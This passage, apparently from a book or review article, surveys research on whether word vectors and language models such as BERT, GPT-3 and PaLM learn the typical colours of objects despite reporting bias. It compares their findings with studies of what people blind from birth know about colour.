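The most encouraging results come from a different way of reading the same vectors. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, draw a line between the vectors of two opposites, such as "small" and "large", and see where other words fall along it. They call this semantic projection. With invented two-number vectors, let "small" be (1, 3) and "large" be (4, 1). Subtracting one from the other gives a size direction of (3, −2). To place an animal on the scale, multiply its numbers by those of the direction and add the results:

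| | Vector | Position on the size scale |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | (2, 5) | 2×3 − 5×2 = −4 |
| horse | (5, 4) | 5×3 − 4×2 = 7 |
| tiger | (7, 7) | 7×3 − 7×2 = 7 |
| whale | (7, 2) | 7×3 − 2×2 = 17 |

In this example, "horse" is closer overall to "whale" than to "tiger", but horses and tigers get the same estimated size. A line from "safe" to "dangerous" could separate "horse" from "tiger".

Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors and three words for each end of a scale, averaging the nine differences between opposite ends. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a scale, such as animals by size or sports by danger, and asked 25 people to rate the items in each. The median correlation between projection and ratings was 0.47, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 in 25 of the 52 combinations. For a typical combination, projection put 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with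 50% by chance. Evelina Fedorenko, one of the researchers, calls co-occurrence a powerful source of learning about things a person may never have perceived directly (McGovern Institute, *What words can convey*, 2022).

Results varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names on a scale from male to female, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain most of these failures. Grand and colleagues suggest that some kinds of knowledge may come up too rarely in writing to shape the vectors, which would be another example of reporting bias.

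The subtraction was essential. With only one end of the scale, such as "large", the median correlation fell to 0.06, and measuring the distance from an item to one end did even worse. "Large" and "small" occur in similar contexts, as do "black" and "white", and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. Searching for the color word nearest to "crow" involves no such subtraction, so some of the poor results for color may come from how researchers read the vectors. A line from "white" to "black" might have placed crows correctly.

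This study doesn't support that conclusion, because it didn't test color. Size and danger each range between two opposites, but the eleven basic colors don't lie on a single line. Grand and colleagues mention color only as a possible extension that might need more dimensions. Size also affects which verbs people use with an object, while color rarely does. Other researchers have used projection to study blind people's color associations that do range between opposites, such as whether a color seems warm or cold.

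For cars, a projection would answer only one of the four readings. The position of "car" on a line from "white" to "blue" is a number that means little without the numbers for trucks or refrigerators. The comparison might show that writing about cars leans further toward blue than writing about refrigerators does. A learner would need the true color shares of other objects to calibrate the scale and turn that result into an estimate that 6% of cars are blue.

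## Language models asked for the typical color of things

Researchers who use word vectors have to choose how to get a color from the numbers, and some of the poor results may come from a bad choice. A language model can answer in words, so researchers give it the beginning of a sentence, called a prompt, such as "Most bananas are", and check which color word it gives the highest probability.

### Completing "Most bananas are"

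A language model assigns a probability to every word it could produce next. After "Most bananas are", much of that probability goes to words like "imported" or "sweet", so researchers keep only the eleven basic color words and rescale:

$$\text{share of yellow} = \frac{P(\text{yellow} \mid \text{Most bananas are})}{\sum_c P(c \mid \text{Most bananas are})}$$

This is the same division as for phrase counts, with predicted probabilities in place of the counts. A count of "yellow banana" covers only that phrase, but the model's probability depends on everything it learned from its training text, including how writers use the word "most".

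The method depends on the type of model. GPT-2 and its successors predict the next word, so researchers can score the sentence with each of the eleven colors and keep the most probable version. BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT learned by filling in hidden words, so the gap can be anywhere in the sentence. Researchers sometimes put a few completed examples, such as "most lemons have the color yellow", before the question. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the model itself.

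The prompt suits bananas better than cars, because no color accounts for most cars and so none of the eleven words makes "Most cars are ..." true. The test is also better at finding a model's first choice than at finding what it has learned about proportions. Well-informed writers who had to finish that sentence with a color would all write "white", though only 29% of new cars are white, and a model that had learned from them would give white nearly all of the probability.

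### Small models stayed close to the text

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) repeated some of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using language models instead of counts. Shwartz and Choi collected American statistics on how often people do or experience things, from blinking to being murdered, and compared them with the probabilities that models gave to completions of sentences like "The person is ...". BERT's most probable verb for that sentence was "killed".

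The models did better than counts on some frequent actions that people rarely write about, such as blinking and eating. They did worse on thinking and breathing, and they exaggerated rare events even more than the counts did. Overall, the counts were closer to the real frequencies, with a divergence of 2.94, against 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The kind of training text also seems to matter. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia, overestimated the frequency of dying, perhaps because so many Wikipedia articles are about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on text from the web, overestimated the frequency of newsworthy events such as arrests.

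Shwartz and Choi point out that a model's scores aren't really frequencies, though people often use them to measure plausibility. "The person is breathing" is an odd thing to write, even though people know that everyone breathes.

They also tested language models on the unmet expectations that Gordon and Schubert had collected from text. A language model might recognize such expectations without finding each one in a sentence. Given a situation and two possible outcomes, GPT-2 picked the right one 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. Adding sentences with "yet" and "but surprisingly" usually made the models worse. One model rated it plausible that a man ran out of onions and "yet, for some reason the cook's eyes did not water". It had learned to associate onions with watering eyes but seemed to ignore the "not".

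Shwartz and Choi took Wikipedia sentences in which a color word describes a noun, hid the color word and had BERT and RoBERTa predict it. The models got 49% to 56% right, and 68% to 70% after further training on about 1.2 million such sentences.

The problem with the test is that the right answer is whatever color the Wikipedia writer used, so a model scores well by reproducing how often colors appear in the text. In those sentences, the most common color for bananas is green. Before the extra training, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa both ranked "black" first in "The ... banana is tasty". Afterwards both ranked "green" first, which counts as an improvement under this answer key. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the key is biased toward the unusual and contains oddities like "blue cat".

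Paik and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with people's estimates in CoDa. They tested 14 text-only models, using plural prompts such as "Most bananas are" and singular ones such as "This banana is". The models' average correlation with people's estimates was 0.40 for single-color objects, 0.42 for multi-color objects and 0.43 for any-color objects. Their average correlation with the book counts was higher, at about 0.63 for all three groups, so the models had learned the colors in text better than the colors people see.

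Paik and colleagues also conclude that models struggle most with single-color objects, as reporting bias would predict, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap between 0.40 and 0.43 is small compared with the variation among objects, and rank correlation is a harsh measure for single-color objects. Nearly all carrots are orange, for example, so much of the score depends on putting ten rare colors in the right order. On top-1 accuracy, the best versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa did best on single-color objects, at 40% and 43%, though both were slightly below the 44% achieved by counting phrases in books.

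On a scale where a perfect correlation is 100, the models' average correlation with people was about 5 points lower than the counts' for single-color objects and 6 points lower for multi-color ones. Paik and colleagues describe this as amplifying the bias. But the average includes some very small models, and the larger RoBERTa was closer to people than the counts were in every group, by 5 to 10 points on one of the correlation measures.

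They inferred that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand, since nobody could remove reporting bias from that much text. Their results already hinted that larger models would do better. Across all objects, GPT-2's top-1 accuracy rose steadily from 27% to 36% as its number of parameters, the values a model learns, grew from 124 million to 1.5 billion.

### Captions, shapes and sizes

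A different kind of text can make a large difference even to a small model. In *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021) collected 109 things with a memory color, psychologists' term for the color people remember an object as having. They kept an item, such as a lemon or an elephant, only if at least 8 of 11 people agreed on its color, a rule that would exclude cars. People's answers matched the majority 94% of the time on average, and BERT's matched it 25% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23%.

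Norlund and colleagues then trained BERT further on 4.7 million image captions, without the images, and its accuracy rose to 72%. Next they repeated the training without the captions that named both a color and one of the objects. This removed only about 6% of the captions, but accuracy fell to 46%.

People who write captions describe a picture in front of them, much as players did when they tagged images in the ESP Game. They apparently mention the usual color often enough for BERT to learn it. The 46% is harder to explain, since no caption left after filtering paired one of the objects with a color. Norlund and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned colors from synonyms that the filter missed, or that it already had the knowledge and needed training on captions to use it.

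*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material and size. Its reference answers came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with people's labels for the things in them. The table gives BERT's top-1 accuracy with ordinary prompts, averaged over several wordings, and after prompt tuning, which replaces the words of the prompt with numbers that a program adjusts on labeled examples.

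| | Color | Shape | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base (110 million parameters) | 12% | 7% | 30% |
| BERT large (340 million) | 30% | 28% | 36% |
| BERT base, tuned prompt | 47% | 76% | 45% |
| BERT large, tuned prompt | 30% | 78% | 53% |

With ordinary prompts, the smaller BERT did no better on shape than random guessing among the twelve options. Zhang and colleagues suspect reporting bias, because Wikipedia mentions shapes less often than colors or materials. But the same model reached 76% with a tuned prompt, so the first score must understate what it had learned about shape. Some of the gain may come from learning, during tuning, which shapes are common answers.

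For size, they checked whether the nouns BERT favored in sentences like "a book is smaller than ..." came from the right size categories. The scores were about 80% for "larger" and 67% for "smaller", and the bigger model did no better. Tuning made both worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models don't have better visual common sense, but their figures for text-only models don't support this very well. The larger BERT did better on color, shape and material with ordinary prompts, and on shape and material with tuned ones. The exception is color with tuned prompts, where the larger model's scores are identical to its scores with ordinary prompts, which suggests that the tuning failed or that someone copied the wrong numbers.

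Zhang and colleagues' other findings agree with earlier work. BERT's color distributions were closer to Wikipedia's than to CoDa's. The most common color for penguins in Wikipedia, for example, is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. They also trained a BERT from scratch on the text of image captions, without the images. It came closer to people's estimates than ordinary BERT did.

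### Much larger models

The small models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the CoDa test on Google's T5 and PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, which have up to 540 billion parameters. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color ...". The correlations in the table are for prompts with five examples.

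| Model | Parameters | Top-1, no examples | Top-1, five examples | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | – | 36% | – | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 18% | 21% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 28% | 29% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 34% | 42% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 56% | 63% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
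| PaLM | 8 billion | 30% | 44% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 34% | 58% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 43% | 65% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

On single-color objects, which reporting bias should affect most, the largest models were right nearly twice as often as the book counts. PaLM reached 81% accuracy and GPT-3 82%, compared with 44% for the counts.

Even those figures are probably too low. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes on single-color objects and found only one that was clearly wrong, red for picnic baskets. The others included yellow for mangoes, where CoDa has orange, and gray for kangaroos, where CoDa has brown.

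The comparison also gave the smaller models an advantage. For each object, Paik and colleagues had reported a model's result with whichever prompt worked best, while Liu and colleagues used one prompt throughout. With that prompt and no examples, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 38% to 7%, no better than guessing.

The largest PaLM also did better than the counts on multi-color and any-color objects, getting about 55% right compared with 32%, as calculated from the totals. Writers have more reason to state the colors of these objects, so part of this improvement may have little to do with reporting bias. Performance also didn't depend only on size. Without examples, T5 with 3 billion parameters got 44%, slightly more than the largest PaLM.

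Liu and colleagues emphasize the last column of the table. As the models grow, their agreement with the book counts levels off or falls slightly while their agreement with people keeps rising. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that large models don't succeed by memorizing which words occur side by side. That seems right, but two things complicate it.

Without examples, agreement with the counts kept rising with model size, from 0.49 to 0.65 for GPT-3 and from 0.62 to 0.66 for PaLM. The largest PaLM agreed better with the books than with people when tested without them. The five examples are therefore part of the reason the large models diverge from the counts.

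The other complication is that the largest PaLM's ranking of the colors still resembles the text more than it should. Its correlation with the book counts is 0.60. People's estimates have a correlation of 0.44 with the counts, so a model that reproduced those estimates exactly would also be at 0.44. Even so, PaLM's top-ranked color is right far more often than the color with the highest count.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, found a similar improvement in OPT, a family of text-only models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their test offers two colors, such as green and black for a melon, and the model has to give the sentence with the right color a higher probability. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The averages they report imply that accuracy on color rose from about 70% in the smallest OPT model to 83% in the largest. BERT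 and RoBERTa stayed at about 49%.

This test is easier than CoDa because a model offered yellow and black for a banana can choose yellow without having to reject green.

As the models got larger, accuracy at comparing the sizes of two objects rose from 46% to 59%, but accuracy at comparing their heights stayed at about 56%. All four OPT models scored 50% at judging which of two objects is heavier. Color may be easier because writers do name the colors of things, if selectively, but they seldom have a reason to say that a hair dryer weighs more than a Lego brick. So the results for color don't show that large models can learn every obvious fact from text.

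### Why the larger models do better

If the color counts fit a world of yellow bananas as well as one of green bananas, a model can't determine the typical color from the counts alone, however many parameters it has. The large models must have used information missing from the phrase counts, or an assumption that happened to be right. Liu and colleagues discuss several possibilities.

One possible explanation is that the models use longer stretches of text. The counts include only color words directly before the object's name, so they miss a recipe where one sentence mentions bananas and the next says to wait until the skin turns yellow. If passages like these favor yellow, the text is less misleading than it appears from the phrase counts. Researchers could test this by counting color words over the length of passage that a model processes at once, but they would need to work out what each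 color describes. Bruni and colleagues' whole-document vectors couldn't do this.

Another possibility is that large models have learned what "most" implies. Writers may call a particular banana green, but they don't write that most bananas are green. Liu and colleagues replaced "most" in the prompt for the largest GPT-3, without examples, and measured how often it still gave the typical color:

| Prompt | Typical color first |
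|---|---|
| It is known that most bananas have the color ... | 55.5% |
| It is known that all bananas have the color ... | 49.9% |
| It is known that bananas have the color ... | 46.3% |
| It is known that some bananas have the color ... | 27.3% |
| It is known that few bananas have the color ... | 22.5% |
| It is known that no bananas have the color ... | 14.0% |

The figures are averages over all the objects in CoDa, with bananas used here as the example. The model clearly responds to these words, including "no", whereas the models in Shwartz and Choi's onion example seemed to ignore "not". But "most" can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy without it was still 10 points above the book counts. The words "It is known that" may have a similar effect, since they also introduce general facts. A sentence about a particular banana, such as "She peeled the ... banana", would be a better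 comparison. If a large model fills that gap with "green" but completes "Most bananas are" with "yellow", it has learned both what writers say about particular bananas and what is typical of bananas.

The models' training text may also include the answer. Encyclopedias, school texts and children's books sometimes include the statement that bananas are yellow. Such sentences are rare, but a large model learns from so much text that it may retain a statement that appears only a few times. According to Kamath and colleagues, researchers solved the problem for text-only models by building large collections of deliberately stated common-sense facts, which supply what ordinary writing omits. If this is the main explanation, large models have learned which sentences to rely on rather than how to correct for reporting bias.

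The models are less likely to have memorized CoDa itself. Paik and colleagues released it in October 2021, and the training text of the largest GPT-3 model ended in June 2021. PaLM came out later but did no better.

Part of the improvement may come from interpreting the question better. The five examples raised the largest PaLM's score on single-color objects from 53% to 81%. They show what kind of answer the researcher wants, but they concern other objects, so they can't have taught the model that bananas are yellow. They barely helped the smallest GPT-3. Small models can be very sensitive to wording. In *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), a model trained on only 100 million words scored slightly below chance on visual properties when the test sentences were short statements with "is" or "are".

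Small models may therefore have learned more about color than their answers suggest. Paik and colleagues trained a simple program to predict people's color distributions from the internal numbers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After learning from 311 labeled objects, its predictions for objects it hadn't seen had an average correlation of about 0.55 with people's estimates. The largest GPT-3, given five examples, averaged 0.57. The comparison is rough, because the program had far more examples and could learn how CoDa's raters tend to spread their ratings. But on this measure, it closes much of the gap between a small model and one more than a thousand times its size.

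These explanations are compatible, but an experiment could separate them by changing the training text with a filter like Norlund and colleagues'. Researchers could train one copy of a large model on all the text, a second on text without general statements about the colors of things, and a third on text without phrases like "yellow banana" and "green banana". If only the second copy gave the wrong color for bananas, the general statements would be the source. If it still produced "yellow", it would have to get the color from longer passages or from what it had learned about similar objects.

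An invented fruit would give researchers even more control. They could add 10,000 mentions of it to the training text, calling it "green" in 60 and "yellow" in 40, the same ambiguous counts as in the earlier banana example. An answer of "yellow" would mean the model had corrected for writers leaving out the usual color, while "green" would mean it had followed the counts. Adding a single sentence such as "this fruit is yellow when ripe" would then show how much a general statement affects the answer.

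### Whole distributions and newer models

Larger models haven't made word frequencies irrelevant. *Faithful-Patchscopes* measured the gap between how often each noun occurs with its most frequent color and with its second most frequent color in a collection of training text. It then examined color errors in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards but newer than PaLM and GPT-3. For each one-standard-deviation increase in the gap, the odds of an error were 5.7 to 9.3 times as high. Still, the gap alone separated errors from correct answers only slightly better than chance.

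For cars, the whole distribution of colors is more interesting than the first choice. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, asked GPT-4 to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly it associates each of 71 colors with each of 70 concepts, from bananas and cars to justice. They identified each color by its six-character web code, such as #FFFFFF for white. For comparison, 720 people had rated patches of the same colors.

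GPT-4's color ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings across the concepts, and taking the mean of ten answers raised it only to 0.69. The correlation between two groups of people was much higher, at 0.93. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.90 for apples and 0.61 for strawberries.

GPT-4 did best on concepts associated with only a few colors. Once Mukherjee and colleagues accounted for how concentrated the associations were, whether a concept was concrete or abstract made no reliable difference. Cars come in many colors, so GPT-4 would probably do worse on them. Among the other vehicles, it fell well short of human agreement on boats.

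How strongly people associate a color with an object can also differ from how common that color is. People may associate red strongly with cars because of sports cars and fire engines, while knowing that few cars are red. GPT-4 could match their ratings perfectly and still give the wrong share of cars for each color. Asking what share of new cars are blue would be a better test, though a model could answer by repeating a figure from a paint company's report.

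The color codes point to a source of information that phrase counts ignore. Mukherjee and colleagues note that web pages contain drawings written as code, with the colors given, next to text about what the drawings show. Someone who writes code for a drawing of a banana has to specify yellow or the banana won't be yellow, so Grice's reason for leaving out the obvious doesn't apply. Such code would include a banana's usual color nearly every time, but nobody has measured how much models learn about color this way.

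The journal version, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), adds a practical test in which people interpreted the colors in charts. Color schemes based on GPT-4's ratings sometimes worked better than those based on human ratings.

GPT-4 also learned from images, as do today's leading models, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. The 2024 paper notes that the details of that training are unclear. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* offers some evidence that the images weren't essential. When GPT models judged how similar pairs of colors were, their answers reproduced the color wheel, and training on images didn't clearly give GPT-4 an advantage on visual judgments in particular. But a model could learn which colors resemble each other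 without learning which objects have them.

Image-trained models now associate objects with their usual colors so strongly that they can misreport the colors in a picture. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), some of these models reported an object's usual color when the picture contained no color. Experiments on the typical colors of bananas and carrots would now be more useful on large models trained only on text, such as OPT, because their answers can't come from pictures.

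For blue cars, the test needs another control. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), named after a board game in which players guess a color from a word, gave models nonsense words as clues. Some models answered more or less at random, but many tended to choose blues. A model that completes "Most cars are" with "blue" may have learned something about cars, or it may default to blue when it lacks other information.

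Researchers can check how the word "cars" affects a model's answer by replacing it with a made-up word and comparing the results. Suppose blue gets a share of 0.4 after "Most cars are" and 0.5 after "Most blickets are". Blue might still be the model's top answer for cars, but the word "cars" would have made it less likely.

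## What blind people know about color

People blind from birth have never seen color, so whatever they know about the color of bananas must have come from other people. The philosopher John Locke argued that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still believe that "yellow" was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) contrast this view with the case of Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Landau and Gleitman described in 1985. Kelli knew that people can perceive colors only with their eyes, and that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

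Color is a better test of what people can learn from language than most visual knowledge, because no sense other than sight can detect it. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, contrast it with verbs like "glimmer". Things that glimmer are usually smooth and sharp, so a blind person can connect the word to touch, whereas the feel of a banana doesn't suggest that it is yellow.

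In 2007, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill tested blind people's knowledge of fruit and vegetables. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the blind participants named the colors accurately, but a small subset did not. The blind participants didn't use color when sorting the fruit and vegetables into groups. Kim and colleagues note that this was true even of those who knew that bananas are yellow. Blind and sighted people's judgments of how similar common objects are still had a correlation above 0.88. So a person can know an object's color without it affecting which things seem alike to them. Nearest-word tests of word vectors may similarly miss knowledge that the vectors contain.

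### Sorting thirty animals

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into as many piles as they liked, first by shape, then by skin texture, then by color. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile, then correlated these shares between the groups.

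They also asked people to label their piles, to see how easily sighted people put each attribute into words. If an animal's piles received $N$ words in total, and word $i$ occurred $n_i$ times, the score is

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

which is the probability that two of the words, picked at random, are the same. It is 1 if everyone uses one word and 0 if no word occurs twice.

| | Shape | Texture | Color |
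|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Average sighted person with the other sighted people | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words ($D$) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about color, by a wide margin. Sighted people consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile, and pigs and flamingos in a pink one. The blind group formed no such clusters, and its members agreed with each other barely more than with the sighted. When both groups sorted the animals by where they live, the correlation between them was 0.83, so the blind participants had no general difficulty with sorting.

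The two groups also ordered animals by size and height. Their average rankings were nearly identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the sighted ones ranked elephants above rhinos. But individual blind participants made fewer distinctions. For example, only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

Kim and colleagues propose that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than mainly remembering sighted people's descriptions, such as "elephants are gray". If they relied mainly on descriptions, they should do best on color, which is the easiest to describe, but they did worst on it (last row of the table). Someone who knows that robins are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that robins have them without being told. This works for shape and texture but not for color, because animals of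 the same color, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can have little else in common.

The mistakes fit this account well. In a separate task, half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, like most land mammals. More than half said that sharks have scales, like most fish, while 75% of the sighted participants said skin. (Sharks do have scales, but they are too small to see easily.) Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people the giraffe. Even the blind group's color piles correlated slightly with biological kinship (0.21, against 0.03 for the sighted group).

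### What sighted people say about animals

The argument assumes that sighted people often mention what they find easy to describe. Kim and colleagues considered that people might talk less about animals' colors, but knew of no evidence for it.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for color descriptions of the same 30 animals, counting both "black crow" and "crows are black". For 23 of the 30, the color mentioned most often was not the typical one. Only 25% of color mentions gave the typical color, and "white elephant" was more common than "gray elephant". A learner that picked the most frequent color would therefore be right for 7 animals, or 23%, about as often as with Paik and colleagues' counts from Wikipedia. If blind people learn from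 descriptions this unreliable, we would expect them to know little about color, so the sorting results don't count against learning from descriptions.

Ostarek and colleagues also object that the alternative is circular. Blind people can infer that ostriches have feathers only after learning that ostriches are birds, which they probably also learn from language.

In *Reply to Ostarek et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered with the labels that blind participants had given to their color piles. These labels named an animal's typical color more often than any other, despite the misleading color mentions in the subtitles. Many of those mentions were names or figures of speech, such as the Pink Panther and the Red Lion Hotel. References to pink milk explained why hippos were associated with pink. A counting program adds all of these to its totals, whereas a person who hears about the Red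 Lion Hotel doesn't conclude that lions are red. A listener also learns different things about crows from "this crow is white" and "crows are black."

This seems to rule out simple counting as the way blind people learn colors. But it also weakens inference from kind as an explanation of the colors they get right. People can't infer that an elephant is gray from knowing that it is a mammal, so the blind people who said gray had probably heard or read it. The best remaining explanation is that blind people learn colors from descriptions but give some sentences more weight than others. General statements such as "crows are black" are the obvious candidates for extra weight, because a person can recognize that such a statement is general after hearing it once. Blind people's color knowledge is patchy, perhaps because such statements are rare.

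### Whether word statistics carry the information

A second group of critics thought that Kim and colleagues had underestimated word statistics. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, ran similar tests on word vectors, which come from programs that do no explicit reasoning. For example, they measured whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The results correlated significantly with how people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and color, and the closest word among "scales", "skin", "fur" and "feathers" was correct well above chance. The vectors also contained much of the information about which animals are related, which could be used for inference from kind.

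Lewis and colleagues found that the vectors encoded color much less than shape, although people agree on what to call the colors. Blind people's knowledge is also weaker for color, and this match somewhat supports the researchers' explanation of that knowledge.

In *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors on every attribute. The vectors matched people on shape but not on texture, and led to mistakes no person made, such as goldfish with feathers. The vectors predicted blind people's color sorting better than sighted people's. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be because how closely animals are related influenced only the blind group's color sorting. If so, the vectors match that sorting partly because both reflect kinship between animals.

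By this point both sides accepted that language is a major source of what blind people know. They still disagreed about whether a person gets from "lion" to "fur" by having learned that the two words occur in similar contexts, or by reasoning that a lion is a mammal and mammals have fur. It is hard to tell which from the 30 familiar animals, because the word vectors also reflect biological kinds. An invented object is a better test, since nobody has word statistics for it.

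### Would two cars be the same color?

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues used invented objects. They also asked about 54 real ones, according to Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021). The participants were 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. The real objects were natural things such as strawberries, manufactured things whose color serves a purpose, such as stop signs, and manufactured things whose color doesn't, such as books and cars.

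When asked for a common color of bananas, 50% of the 20 blind participants said yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. "Green" would also be a defensible answer, since the question asked only for a common color. Still, 50% is well below what Connolly's group found for fruit and vegetables in general.

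The researchers then asked how likely two objects of the same kind, chosen at random, were to have the same color. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed. Both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and both thought a match less likely for two books. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) included cars, the running example here, and confirmed that both blind and sighted people judge two stop signs more likely to be the same color than two cars.

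That question concerns how variable an object's color is. For an object $o$, the probability that two random examples match is

$$P(\text{same color} \mid o) = \sum_c p(c \mid o)^2$$

where $p$ is again the world frequency. With the 2025 production shares, it is about 0.2 for new cars. If 90% of bananas are yellow and 7% are green, it is about 0.8 for bananas. But swapping yellow and green leaves the sum unchanged. People can therefore know exactly how uniform bananas are without knowing which color most of them have, and some of the blind participants seem to have been in roughly this position.

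Phrase counts for bananas left the same uncertainty. Knowing that an object's color varies is more useful for cars. Someone who knows that cars come in many colors won't conclude from a few blue cars that most are blue, but they can't tell from this knowledge alone that white is the most common color.

To test whether people reason about color or recall facts, the researchers described an imaginary island with objects whose colors participants could not have already known, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power and a yellow device that sprayed odorless chemicals in the home. Participants judged how likely the next object of the same kind was to have the same color. Both groups again expected natural objects, and manufactured ones whose color had a purpose, to be more uniform in color than the other objects. When the researchers asked why real objects have the colors they do,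 about half of each group attributed colors like those of stop signs to convention, and a quarter said that the color made the object easier to see.

These results support Kim's account of how people reason about variability. They don't rule out that a learner starting from word statistics could reason the same way, because the descriptions of the invented objects used ordinary words. Phrase counts also contain a clue to variability, since writers mention an object's color more often when that kind of object comes in many colors.

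Blind people do learn some arbitrary colors. Hauptman and colleagues report that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, which they could learn only from someone stating it. Perhaps people mention the color of school buses more often than the color of bananas because the buses' color has a purpose worth explaining. Marina Bedny, who worked on the studies by Kim and colleagues, thinks blind people pick up their knowledge of color casually, from conversation and reading. When in childhood this happens is an open question (Medical Xpress, *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way*, 2021).

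### Red is hot, and fairy tale books are colorful

Word statistics are a better guide to what people associate with colors than to which objects have those colors. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) reanalyzed ratings from 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, who had placed nine colors on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. The researchers used projection to place the color words on the same scales.

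With vectors from a collection of fiction, a difference of one standard deviation in the projections predicted a difference of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Allowing for obvious pairs such as "unripe" and "green" lowered these figures only to 0.58 and 0.37. Fiction predicted the ratings better than a general web collection about ten times its size. Van Paridon and colleagues think this is mainly because novels use idioms in which characters turn blue with cold or green with jealousy. Writers who use such phrases state the association outright, so it isn't lost to reporting bias.

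However, if blind people took their associations directly from these statistics, one might expect the vectors to predict their ratings at least as well as they predict sighted people's. The blind raters also varied more among themselves, which may explain part of the difference. Similarly, in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018), people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people did, but less strongly.

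Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and having many colors helped only one object in each pair do its job. A fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, for example, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. An average blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for an average sighted participant. Both groups' estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how much colorfulness helps the object's function, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colors grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colorful.

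Hauptman and colleagues gave the same task to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text, though OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained GPT-4. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual people, blind or sighted. For the difference within each pair, its estimates correlated with the blind group's at 0.60 and with the sighted group's at 0.23, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. But the blind group's estimates correlated slightly more with GPT-4's than with the sighted group's (0.51), which could also suggest some similarity between blind people and GPT-4, though 30 pairs are too few to rank these correlations with confidence.

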